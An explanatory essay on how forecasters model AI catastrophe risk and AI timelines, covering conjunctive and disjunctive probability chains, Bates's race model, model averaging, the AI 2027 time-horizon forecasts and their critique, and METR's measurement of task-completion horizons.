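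Carlsmith thought the argument for AI risk needs at least three claims: that advanced AI arrives, that alignment is hard, and that people fail to deal with it. But he was considering a higher probability for step five, that AI takes over if it does a trillion dollars of damage, because most of the worlds with that much damage may be ones in which it takes over.

### When to multiply and when to add

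A list of alternatives can mislead in the opposite direction. The forum writer TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, points out that small overestimates accumulate when any one of many paths is enough. If six independent paths to catastrophe each have a 5% probability, the chance that at least one happens is 26.5%, but if each is given 10%, the chance is 46.9%. If the paths are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up to 30% and 60%. TFD notes that people rarely do this calculation, and instead describe a case as disjunctive and rely on the length of the list to make an impression.

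A long chain of steps doesn't have to give a tiny probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used one to estimate when AI will be able to replace most human labour. To avoid excluding alternative routes, they made only one strong assumption about the technology, that it will run on semiconductors powered by electricity. They also adjusted the later steps for a world already close to such AI, where they expected more danger from war and regulation but less from natural pandemics. The same framework gave about 41% for 2100, so the length of the chain didn't force the low answer for 2043, though the inputs for 2043 could still be wrong.

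One critic of their essay also made a six-stage argument, estimating the chance that a forecaster would not set the probability of each step too low. The estimates started at 90% and fell to 50%. Their product was 8%, so the critic concluded that the essay's model was almost certainly wrong.

Most risks involve both steps that must occur together and alternative paths to the same outcome. Engineers represent both in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applies this method to AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. If a failure requires several independent events together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of those events is enough, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of not happening and subtracts the product from 1.

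The table shows the same six dangerous events arranged in four ways. Each event has a mean probability of 0.6 and is independent of the others.

| What catastrophe requires | Mean probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All six events | 4.7% |
| Either of two groups of three | 38.5% |
| Any of three pairs | 73.8% |
| Any one event | 99.6% |

The last figure is higher than the 95.3% in the safeguards model because 0.6 is now the chance that each danger occurs rather than the chance that each protection holds.

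### A race between three outcomes

Carlsmith's steps have no dates apart from the 2070 deadline, so nothing in his model can happen first and prevent the catastrophe. In 2023, Bates wrote a second essay for Open Philanthropy's contest that replaced the chain of steps with three possible outcomes, where whichever happens first decides the result. An AI might get out of control and cause a catastrophe, people might solve alignment so completely that this danger disappears, or some other disaster, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government, might ruin humanity's future.

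Bates took the probabilities and dates for AI from the 2022 survey and set AI to arrive before 2070 in every run. Bates then simulated thousands of races, drawing the dates at random from the respondents' answers, but fixed the probability of each step at its mean so that any change in the result would come from the new structure. The risk of an out-of-control catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, nearly a third. Bates at one point calls this a 30% increase, but the essay's figures show a decrease.

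The respondents' median dates were 2054 to 2057 for the catastrophe, depending on how Bates asked, and 2060 for solving alignment. In a model that used only these medians, alignment would always come a few years too late. But about 20% of respondents expected alignment to come first, and a model that draws the dates at random will sometimes put it first. For example, if the catastrophe is due in 2055, solving alignment in 2060 never prevents it, but if alignment is equally likely to be solved in 2050, 2060 or 2070, it prevents the catastrophe a third of the time.

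Uncertainty about dates can therefore change the mean risk in a race, whereas uncertainty about independent probabilities doesn't change the mean risk in a chain. This also means the new structure couldn't have produced most of the fall by itself. Bates notes that without uncertainty about the dates, the same runner would win every time it finished.

The total risk of disaster falls by less than the AI risk does, because in some runs where AI doesn't cause a catastrophe first, another disaster does. Drawing the dates at random may also exaggerate the fall in AI risk. If people who expect a late catastrophe also tend to expect late alignment, pairing one person's catastrophe date with another's alignment date will produce runs in which alignment arrives in time, though neither person predicted that.

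Bates then compared races in which AI arrives in 2024 with races in which it arrives in 2070. The later date roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to solve alignment. On average, each year of delay raised the chance of a good future by about 0.1 percentage points, although Bates doubted the model was good enough to support such a figure.

Bates lists several other weaknesses of the race model. It treats alignment as a single event, when progress may come in stages. Money or expertise may limit progress more than time does. Governments might speed up or slow down alignment research as the danger becomes clearer, and neither Bates's model nor Carlsmith's handles this well. The race model is also more complicated, and Bates found it awkward to add dates to a structure designed for a chain of coin flips. Carlsmith's model avoids some of these mistakes by making no claim about when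 alignment happens. Bates therefore considers the race model better suited to a question with a deadline, but not better in general.

### Averaging over rival models

A forecaster who can't choose between two structures can average their answers, weighting each by the probability that it is the right model. This follows from the law of total probability if exactly one of the models is right. With a 90% weight on the six-step model and 10% on the safeguards model, the risk is 0.9 × 4.7% + 0.1 × 95.3%, or 13.8%. With equal weights it is 50%. Each percentage point of weight shifted to the safeguards model raises the risk by about 0.9 percentage points.

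A forecaster can use evidence to update the weights when the models predict different things. Suppose the weights start equal, and then something happens that had an 80% probability under the six-step model and a 20% probability under the safeguards model. The weights become 80% and 20%, and the risk falls to 22.8%. But if both models predict several quiet years before any catastrophe, a quiet year is equally likely under each and doesn't change the weights.

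Events short of catastrophe may be more informative. Soares expected people to waste any warning from a damaging but survivable AI accident, as he thought they were wasting the warning from covid-19, whereas Carlsmith cited the strong public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Government responses to serious AI incidents are therefore some evidence about whose model to trust, although an adequate response to a small accident wouldn't show that people could stop a much more capable system.

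An equal-weight average still depends on which models are included. If someone publishes a second version of the safeguards model that gives the same 95.3%, the average rises from 50% to 65.1% without any new evidence about AI. Rival models may also cover different periods. Carlsmith's 5% covers the period to 2070 and Soares's 90% covers the lifetimes of people now alive, so a forecaster would have to convert them to the same period before averaging.

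*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to bring rival arguments about AI catastrophe together in one map, which shows the main hypotheses and disagreements and how they depend on one another. The project started from an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, added a literature review and expert advice, and built software that could take probabilities as inputs.

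The interactive model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* combines Carlsmith's steps with broader arguments, such as the worry that humanity could lose its position as the most powerful species. Users choose how to weight the two, and how much to trust each of Carlsmith's reviewers. A weight of 3 makes Carlsmith's steps count three times as much as the broader arguments, so if the steps gave 5% and the arguments 25%, the weighted average would be 10%.

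This makes a user's assumptions visible, but it doesn't show which weights are reasonable. The model also had only one detailed account of how a catastrophe would happen, so users couldn't compare a conjunctive structure with a disjunctive one. The article proposed adding a model in which success is conjunctive.

The model also had the same problem as Bates's mixed survey answers. It fitted a separate distribution to the reviewers' answers for each step and treated the steps as independent. Half of the resulting risk distribution lay below 1%, although the reviewers' median risk was 9.15%.

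### From 3.38% to 17.42%

Two recent forecasts by the same person show how strongly such choices can affect the answer. The forecaster published a 3.38% probability of AI doom in 2025 and raised it to 17.42% in 2026. Both numbers start from eleven claims collected by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk. Each claim would be a reason not to expect doom, such as that AGI is a long way off or that AI developers already have a safe process, so doom requires all eleven to be false.

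Multiplying the forecaster's probabilities gave 37.5% in 2025 and 42.22% in 2026. Eleven steps at 50% would have given 0.05%. The forecaster's probabilities must have averaged about 92% per step, which shows that people don't always choose middling probabilities when a chain is long.

In 2025 the forecaster reduced the 37.5% for three reasons the chain left out. Earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting near-term events) gave much lower estimates, and AI developers and government officials didn't seem alarmed. Together these adjustments cut the odds of doom by a factor of about 17.

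The 2026 forecast drops the first and third adjustments. The forecaster now thinks that most people who predicted doom in the past had no relevant expertise, and that if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Insiders' apparent calm was also weak evidence, since they might have had other reasons to keep quiet. Many have since spoken up, including more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who signed a statement in July 2026 calling for government help to pace AI progress.

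The superforecasters stayed in the model, but in a different way. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in May and June 2026, their median probability was 0.88% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The forecaster gave this a 60% weight and the chain a 40% weight:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Applying the old 17-fold cut in the odds to the new 42.22% would have given 4.1%. On this calculation, new answers to the eleven claims account for 0.7 points of the 14-point rise, and the new way of adjusting them accounts for the other 13.3.

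The forecaster admits that the 60% weight on the superforecasters is largely arbitrary. The superforecasters have a good record on short-term questions, but they gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Raising their weight to 80% would lower the answer to 9.1%, and keeping it at 60% but averaging the log odds would give 4.9%. The method is therefore much too imprecise to justify the two decimal places in 17.42%.

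### Does structure matter more than the inputs?

Bates's second essay argues that people who study AI risk refine their parameters and neglect their models' structure. The neglect seems real, since Bates found many methods for estimating inputs but only one published structure, Carlsmith's. That doesn't show that structure matters more than parameters. Measuring the effect of each as a change in odds allows a fair comparison between low and high probabilities.

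| What changed | Before | After | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: Soares's answers replace Carlsmith's in the six steps | 5.1% | 69% | multiplied by 41 |
| Structure: Soares answers three steps instead of six | 69% | 77% | multiplied by 1.5 |
| Structure: Bates's chain becomes a race | 9.8% | 6.7% | divided by 1.5 |
| Inputs: the 2026 forecaster's new answers, with the old adjustments | 3.4% | 4.1% | multiplied by 1.2 |
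| Structure: the 2026 forecaster's new adjustments | 4.1% | 17.4% | multiplied by 5 |

The largest change comes from two people answering the same six questions differently. Structure matters more in the 2026 forecast, but the race model changes the odds much less than Soares's inputs do, even though Bates offered it as proof that structure is important. These cases are too few to support a general ranking of structure and inputs.

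Structure alone doesn't explain why the made-up models give 4.7% and 95.3% with the same numbers. The inputs also represent different beliefs about the world, because 60% is the chance that a step towards catastrophe happens in one model and the chance that a safeguard holds in the other. Someone who switched models would have to estimate the inputs again. A perfectly consistent forecaster would then get the same overall probability from any complete breakdown of the problem, so a large difference between two breakdowns is a sign that some inputs are wrong or some paths are missing.

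Soares recommended checking for this by listing the conditions for catastrophe and for survival separately, then trying to reconcile the two lists. Carlsmith's steps give a 5.1% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and Soares's three illustrative conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. If each list is enough for its outcome, the remaining 72.4% covers worlds that neither list describes, such as one where alignment is hard and people have little time to prepare but survive anyway. The total risk could be anywhere from 5.1% to 77.5%, depending on how much of that 72.4% ends in catastrophe.

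## How timeline models turn uncertain growth rates into dates

Carlsmith's first step, that dangerous AI systems become feasible by 2070, is a forecast about a date. Most models that produce such forecasts start from something that grows, such as the length of task AI can complete, and estimate when it will reach the level a milestone requires. If the measure now stands at *A*, the milestone needs *B*, and the measure doubles every *D* months, then

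doublings needed = log₂(*B*/*A*)

time to the milestone = doublings needed × *D*.

With a doubling time of five months, a milestone 5, 10 or 15 doublings away arrives in 25, 50 or 75 months. Ten doublings multiply the measure by about a thousand, so a forecaster who misjudges the target by a factor of a thousand misses the date by 50 months. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more when the target is further away. If the true doubling time is seven months, the three dates slip by 10, 20 and 30 months.

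### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Growth may also speed up or slow down. Suppose each doubling takes a fraction *d* of the time the previous one took. The total time for *n* doublings is then

*D* + *dD* + *d*²*D* + … + *d*ⁿ⁻¹*D* = *D*(1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*).

If *d* is below 1, *d*ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total time cannot exceed *D*/(1 − *d*). With a first doubling of five months and *d* at 0.9, the limit is 50 months, so the model reaches every target, however distant, within just over four years. Forecasters call this growth superexponential, meaning faster than exponential.

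| Each doubling compared with the last | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 15 doublings | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 31 months | 80 months | 159 months | no limit |
| Same length | 25 months | 50 months | 75 months | no limit |
| 5% shorter | 23 months | 40 months | 54 months | 100 months |
| 10% shorter | 20 months | 33 months | 40 months | 50 months |
| 15% shorter | 19 months | 27 months | 30 months | 33 months |

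When each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, moving the target from 5 doublings to 15 adds about 20 months instead of 50. The target matters less in this case, but the result depends heavily on *d*, ranging from 30 to 159 months in the table at 15 doublings. It is hard to choose a value of *d* from early data, because the 5% and 10% rows are only two months apart after five doublings.

### Earlier models based on computing power

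For decades, these models projected the growth of computing power toward a target based on the human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews this history. In 1988, Hans Moravec used the number of operations a brain performs per second to predict human-level AI by 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted it for the late 2020s.

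Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain. Cotra treated better algorithms as extra computing power and combined the two into a quantity called effective compute. Doubling the efficiency of the software raises effective compute as much as doubling the hardware. The report's median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

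Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. The research group Epoch AI programmed the model, ran its simulations, and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets visitors enter their own parameters. Davidson's settings gave a date of 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected. With the newer data and its structure unchanged, the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly a decade earlier.

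Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates what it would take for AI to write scientific papers that people can't tell from real ones. One input, the "slowdown factor", is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to recognize a machine's writing. Epoch AI had no reliable data on this, so it polled its own staff. The resulting distribution has a median of 53.1 and runs from 9.84 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th, a nearly thirtyfold range.

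### The curve in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Its *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends the trend in time horizons.

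That method starts from the length of tasks that AI could then complete 80% of the time, which was 15 minutes of a person's work. The median estimate for the first doubling of this length was 4.5 months. The forecasters gave 45% weight to each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, 45% to the doubling time staying constant, and 10% to doublings taking longer. The simulation then speeds up progress to account for AI's help with research.

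In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the model. By the formula above, the 10% curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, even without any speed-up from AI research. This result doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the target. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

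The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and a colleague, disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought it was ten years, and his colleague thought it was six weeks. Starting from 15 minutes and counting 167 working hours in a month, those targets are about 16 and 10 doublings away. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the higher target is reached 28 months after the lower one. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the gap is less than 8 months.

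The curve therefore made the forecast insensitive to some inputs, but halving the first doubling time would still halve the 45 months. A more serious problem was that the original simulation fixed the reduction at 10% in every superexponential run, so its spread of predictions left out uncertainty about one of its most influential inputs. Lifland added that uncertainty in a later version.

titotal also showed how little the past data restrict the choice of curve. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted the measured time horizons about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

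### What the forecasters conceded and defended

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, praises the critique's section on alternative curves and agrees that the original reasoning about the superexponential was underdeveloped. Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had also found mistakes. Fixing a bug titotal found in how the code estimated AI's contribution to research moved the date by nine months. All the corrections together moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

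The 27-month shift is small compared with the uncertainty the forecasters had stated, though it is large for a forecast named after the year 2027. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* lists Lifland's 80% interval for the more complex of their two methods as 2025 to after 2050, and his colleague's as 2025 to 2044.

The authors thought they should have given the superexponential curve more than 45%. A task's length is the time it takes a person, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They also argued that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year ones should then take less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones.

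They answered the nanosecond test by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because on a curve where doublings get quicker as AI improves, a much weaker AI must be at an earlier, slower point. This answer works well for the extreme case. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, and starting that many doublings earlier on the 10% curve delays the infinite horizon by about 160 years. But the correction is small for realistic errors. If the true starting horizon were 7.5 minutes, the delay would be five months.

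A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's later model doubted that horizons must become infinite. The physicist argued that nobody spends more than about ten years of a career on pure software work, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman. Its horizon could then keep growing exponentially, as chess programs have kept improving since they overtook people. The forecasters consider a very long but finite horizon possible, though less likely.

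Even if horizons do become infinite one day, a forecaster still needs to know when the doublings start to get shorter. The estimates here rested mostly on intuition. Without looking at what his answers implied for the model, Lifland compared the difficulty of extending AI from one-hour to four-hour tasks with that of going from one week to four. His answer implied a *d* of about 0.93, meaning each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before. Comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years implied 0.7. If the first doubling takes five months and *d* stays constant, horizons become infinite after about 71 months with a *d* of 0.93, or about 17 months with 0.7. He chose a median of 0.92 for the next model, partly because 0.7 fits the past badly.

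### The AI Futures Model

That next model came out in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, and each simulation reaches a date for it as follows:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain input, such as the present doubling time of the time horizon, *d* and the horizon an Automated Coder needs.
2. Use the time-horizon trend to work out how much effective compute that horizon requires.
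3. Project the leading company's computing power and research staff.
4. Estimate how much of the coding AI has automated, how much this speeds up research, and how much the research improves the software.
5. Move forward in time, repeating steps 3 and 4, until effective compute reaches the requirement.

Later stages simulate how AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, and how fast AI improves once it no longer needs human researchers.

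With Lifland's inputs, the median date was late 2030 and the 90th percentile was 2062. He then adjusted both by hand, mostly to account for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. His final 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085, which put the median 5 years after the 10th percentile and more than 50 years before the 90th.

The new model's dates were three to five years later than those from the old time-horizon method. With every input at its median, the old method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential, while the new model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference between the January 2027 and December 2031 dates.

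| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for inputs, mainly those governing time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year |

Changes to how the model works account for the second and fourth rows, which together make up three of the five years. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress stayed twice as fast forever, which is unrealistic because good ideas get harder to find. The old model also contained the bug titotal had found. The group says that such improvements to the model changed its forecasts more than any new evidence about AI did.

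Much of the remaining disagreement comes from two inputs, *d* and the doubling time. In METR's reading of the model, changing *d* can move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo's own test gave a smaller change. Replacing his superexponential with steady doubling delayed his date by five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of the most recent AI systems, about four months, the date moved up to 2030.

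The other is the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs. In December 2025, Lifland's median was about 125 years and Kokotajlo's was 3 years. The gap is 5.4 doublings, or about 30 months if each doubling takes five and a half months. The AI Futures Project's two forecasters also weigh considerations outside the model, and Lifland guesses that their biggest difference on those is intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents points to full automation in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland expects it to take longer.

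The model also correlates some of its inputs, which is appropriate if the same facts bear on several of them. Inputs that make AI improve quickly at coding tend to occur with inputs that make it improve quickly at research. Research skills compound faster than in the typical AI 2027 run in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027.

### How the forecasts have held up

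The forecasters revised their medians for the Automated Coder twice in the following eight months.

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | first half of 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes its revised forecasts mainly to time horizons continuing to grow at the fast recent pace. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

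The simple doubling formula reproduces Kokotajlo's April revision fairly well. In December he forecast late 2029, which was then about 47 months away, or 8.5 doublings of 5.5 months each. Lowering the target from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, and the remaining 7 take 28 months at the new rate. That gives spring 2028, close to his revised forecast of mid-2028. The match may be partly luck, since the full model contains much more than steady doubling.

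By August the forecasters had begun to extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, as well as time horizons. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be. The AI Futures Project admits that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version before he set his inputs for programmer speed-up.

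The group has also checked AI 2027's predictions against what has happened. In April it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and in August at 70–90%. Part of the increase may be because the August assessment dropped some old predictions. At 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The story's account of coding automation in early 2026 was roughly accurate, but its prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 was not, and it overestimated how much the public would be thinking about AI.

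The December 2025 forecasts now look too late. Kokotajlo had thought it more likely than not that benchmark progress would slow within a year or two. By November 2026, all of the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In December 2025, Lifland had given a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027. A well-calibrated forecaster should see outcomes that early one time in ten, so a single case can't show that his range was wrong.

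### A simpler model with a narrower spread

METR's simpler model, by Thomas Kwa, tracks the share of AI research and development that AI can automate, rather than time horizons. This share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do whatever AI can't, so automating half of the tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining one. Automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% by 100.

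One input is how much effective compute must grow to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. Kwa's range runs from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes growth of about a thousandfold at the low end and 240 millionfold at the high end. Kwa puts current growth at 5-fold a year for software efficiency and 2.6-fold for computing power, or 13-fold together. If that rate held constant, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 at the high end. A roughly 240,000-fold difference in the growth required therefore changes the date by less than five years.

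The full simulation lets automation speed up the software research and slows the growth of computing power after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

A reader thought the model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040, and Kwa replied that his overall views were more uncertain than the model's results. The spread is narrow partly because Kwa drew values for the basic assumptions from triangular distributions, which exclude anything outside fixed limits. He also drew the values independently. If AI research is harder than it looks, automation may be slow and new ideas scarce at the same time, and independent draws will produce too few simulations in which both happen.

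A forecaster who works on the AI Futures Model also doubted that data on programmers' speed-up could narrow the dates much. Kwa replied with a rough calculation that assumed AI could automate at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. If progress followed an S-curve at that pace, the share would reach 99% in late 2031. If the starting share was 30% instead, the date would be about 2041. The 37.5% came from an estimate that AI was worth a 1.6x increase in programmers, which the other forecaster corrected to 1.8x during the discussion. With that correction and the original 20%, the date would be early 2030.

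### Finding the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs a forecaster should work hardest to estimate precisely. The Pardee Center's *Sensitivity Run*, a help page for a model of global development, adds that the analysis can show where a policy would have the most effect. The easiest version changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

The three-input model of the Automated Coder used central values of 2x for the present speed-up, five months for the doubling time and 20x for the required speed-up, which gave an arrival date 21 months after August 2026.

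| Input changed | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Present speed-up | 4x: 13 months | 1.04x: 44 months |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months: 15 months | 7 months: 30 months |
| Speed-up required | 10x: 16 months | 32x: 25 months |

The 4x comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The 1.04x comes from the low end of a METR experiment, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly the lowest believable value. The full AI Futures Model implies the 32x, while the 7 months and 10x are only illustrations. The present speed-up matters most because 1.04x is a gain of only 0.04, so the slower case starts 4.6 doublings further back.

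This kind of table is easy to read, but its results depend on how wide a range the forecaster tries for each input, and it never changes two inputs at once. Suppose a milestone is equally likely to be 5 or 15 doublings away, and the doubling time is equally likely to be 3 or 7 months. Changing one input at a time from the midpoints of 10 doublings and 5 months gives dates 25 to 75 months away. The four possible combinations give 15, 35, 45 and 105 months.

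Variance-based analysis covers all the combinations. For each input, the forecaster fixes its value, averages the output over everything else, and measures how much that average varies as the fixed value changes:

share of variance due to *X* = variance of (mean output given *X*) / total variance of the output.

In the example, the mean date is 25 months if the target is near and 75 if it is far, and the variance between those two means is 625. The mean is 30 months with fast doubling and 70 with slow, a variance of 400. The total variance is 1,125, and the remaining 100 comes from an interaction, because slow doubling adds more months when the target is far.

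| Source of the spread | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Number of doublings needed | 56% | 37% |
| Length of the first doubling | 36% | 57% |
| Interaction | 9% | 6% |

Changing the shape of the curve reverses the ranking of the inputs. A forecaster who expects steady doubling should work on defining the milestone, while one who expects each doubling to be 10% shorter than the last should measure the present doubling time. The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent. If they are linked, they produce part of the variance jointly, and there is no single correct way to divide that part among them.

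METR used a method between the two, changing one input at a time but drawing the others at random. The inputs that delayed 99% automation most were how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute each step of automation takes. The importance of labour relative to computing power hardly affected the date, because both grow quickly in the model. According to Kwa, the date would move past 2036 only if the first two inputs were both high, which is another reason to ask whether they are linked.

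### Why the late dates stretch out

Nearly all of these forecasts have a long right tail, meaning the late dates spread out much further than the early ones. This is partly because the milestone can't arrive before today, and partly because the time left is the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress. Suppose a milestone is 10 doublings away and progress is equally likely to be 1.2, 2.4 or 3.6 doublings a year. The speeds are evenly spaced, but the times are 100, 50 and 33 months. The times average 61 months, while the average speed gives 50.

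Growth is also likely to slow later. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which makes a tenfold increase take 2.4 years, but only 1.25-fold a year in 2058, when a tenfold increase would take more than 10 years at that rate. If doublings take 5 months each for the first four years and 20 months each after that, a target 8 doublings away is reached in 40 months, but one 12 doublings away takes 96 months.

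A year of disappointing progress can leave a forecaster less certain than before. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow the range of predicted dates for the Automated Coder. The project replied that it should on average, but that signs of slower progress might widen the range, because they would shift probability into later decades, when computing power and staff grow more slowly.

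A long tail also separates the most likely date from the median. When AI 2027 came out, 2027 was the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and other newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median. This made it seem that the forecasters had changed their forecasts more than they had.

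Some simulations may never reach the milestone if the model includes a ceiling. The second method in AI 2027 used a test of AI research skill on which the best human performance was 1.5, and the forecasters assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0. They reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. titotal pointed out that all of those are above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 the AI would never match the best humans. The AI Futures Model's curve for automated coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI eventually does all of the coding, whereas Kwa's curve never quite reaches 100%.

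If a milestone never arrives in some simulations, its mean date is undefined, but the lower percentiles can still be calculated. Suppose the milestone never arrives in 20% of simulations. The median is then the date by which 62.5% of the remaining simulations have reached it, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. There is no 90th percentile, since only 80% of the simulations have a date. Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast included a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

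The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August 2026 leave out the possibility that governments or companies deliberately slow or stop AI development. Predicting the actual date requires a separate estimate of that possibility, which should give the forecast a longer tail toward later dates.

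## How measurement error enters a trend forecast

Forecasters have to guess some inputs to their timeline models, such as the time horizon an Automated Coder needs. They can measure others, such as the time horizon of today's AI systems and how fast it has grown. These measurements usually come from METR's tests, but they also have large errors. How far an error moves a forecast date depends on its size and on whether it affects all AI systems equally.

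### From test results to a time horizon

METR tests AI systems on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it sets the length of most tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For tasks without reliable times, it usually uses an expert's estimate. The AI then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

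METR fits a logistic curve to these results. If *t* is the length of a task, then

probability of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = *h*/4^(1/β).

METR chooses the *h* and β that make the AI's actual results most likely. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. These values put the 80% horizon at roughly 70 minutes, about a tenth of the 50% horizon. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

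An AI can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of the same length, even when that length is its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A slightly different set of tasks could therefore have given quite a different horizon.

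### Resampling the tasks

METR estimates this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which reuses the existing results to imitate other sets of tasks:

1. Draw task families (groups of similar tasks) at random from the roughly 80 in the suite, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks within each family in the same way, and then attempts at each task.
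3. Fit the curve to the resampled results and record the horizon.
4. Repeat many times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the horizons.

The resulting intervals often extend a factor of 2 in each direction, and the one for Opus 4.6 was even wider, at 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The best AI two and a half months earlier had a measured horizon of about five hours. In January, Cotra had predicted a best horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The new measurement was compatible both with almost no progress and with more progress than Cotra had expected in the whole year. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but still concluded that the January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

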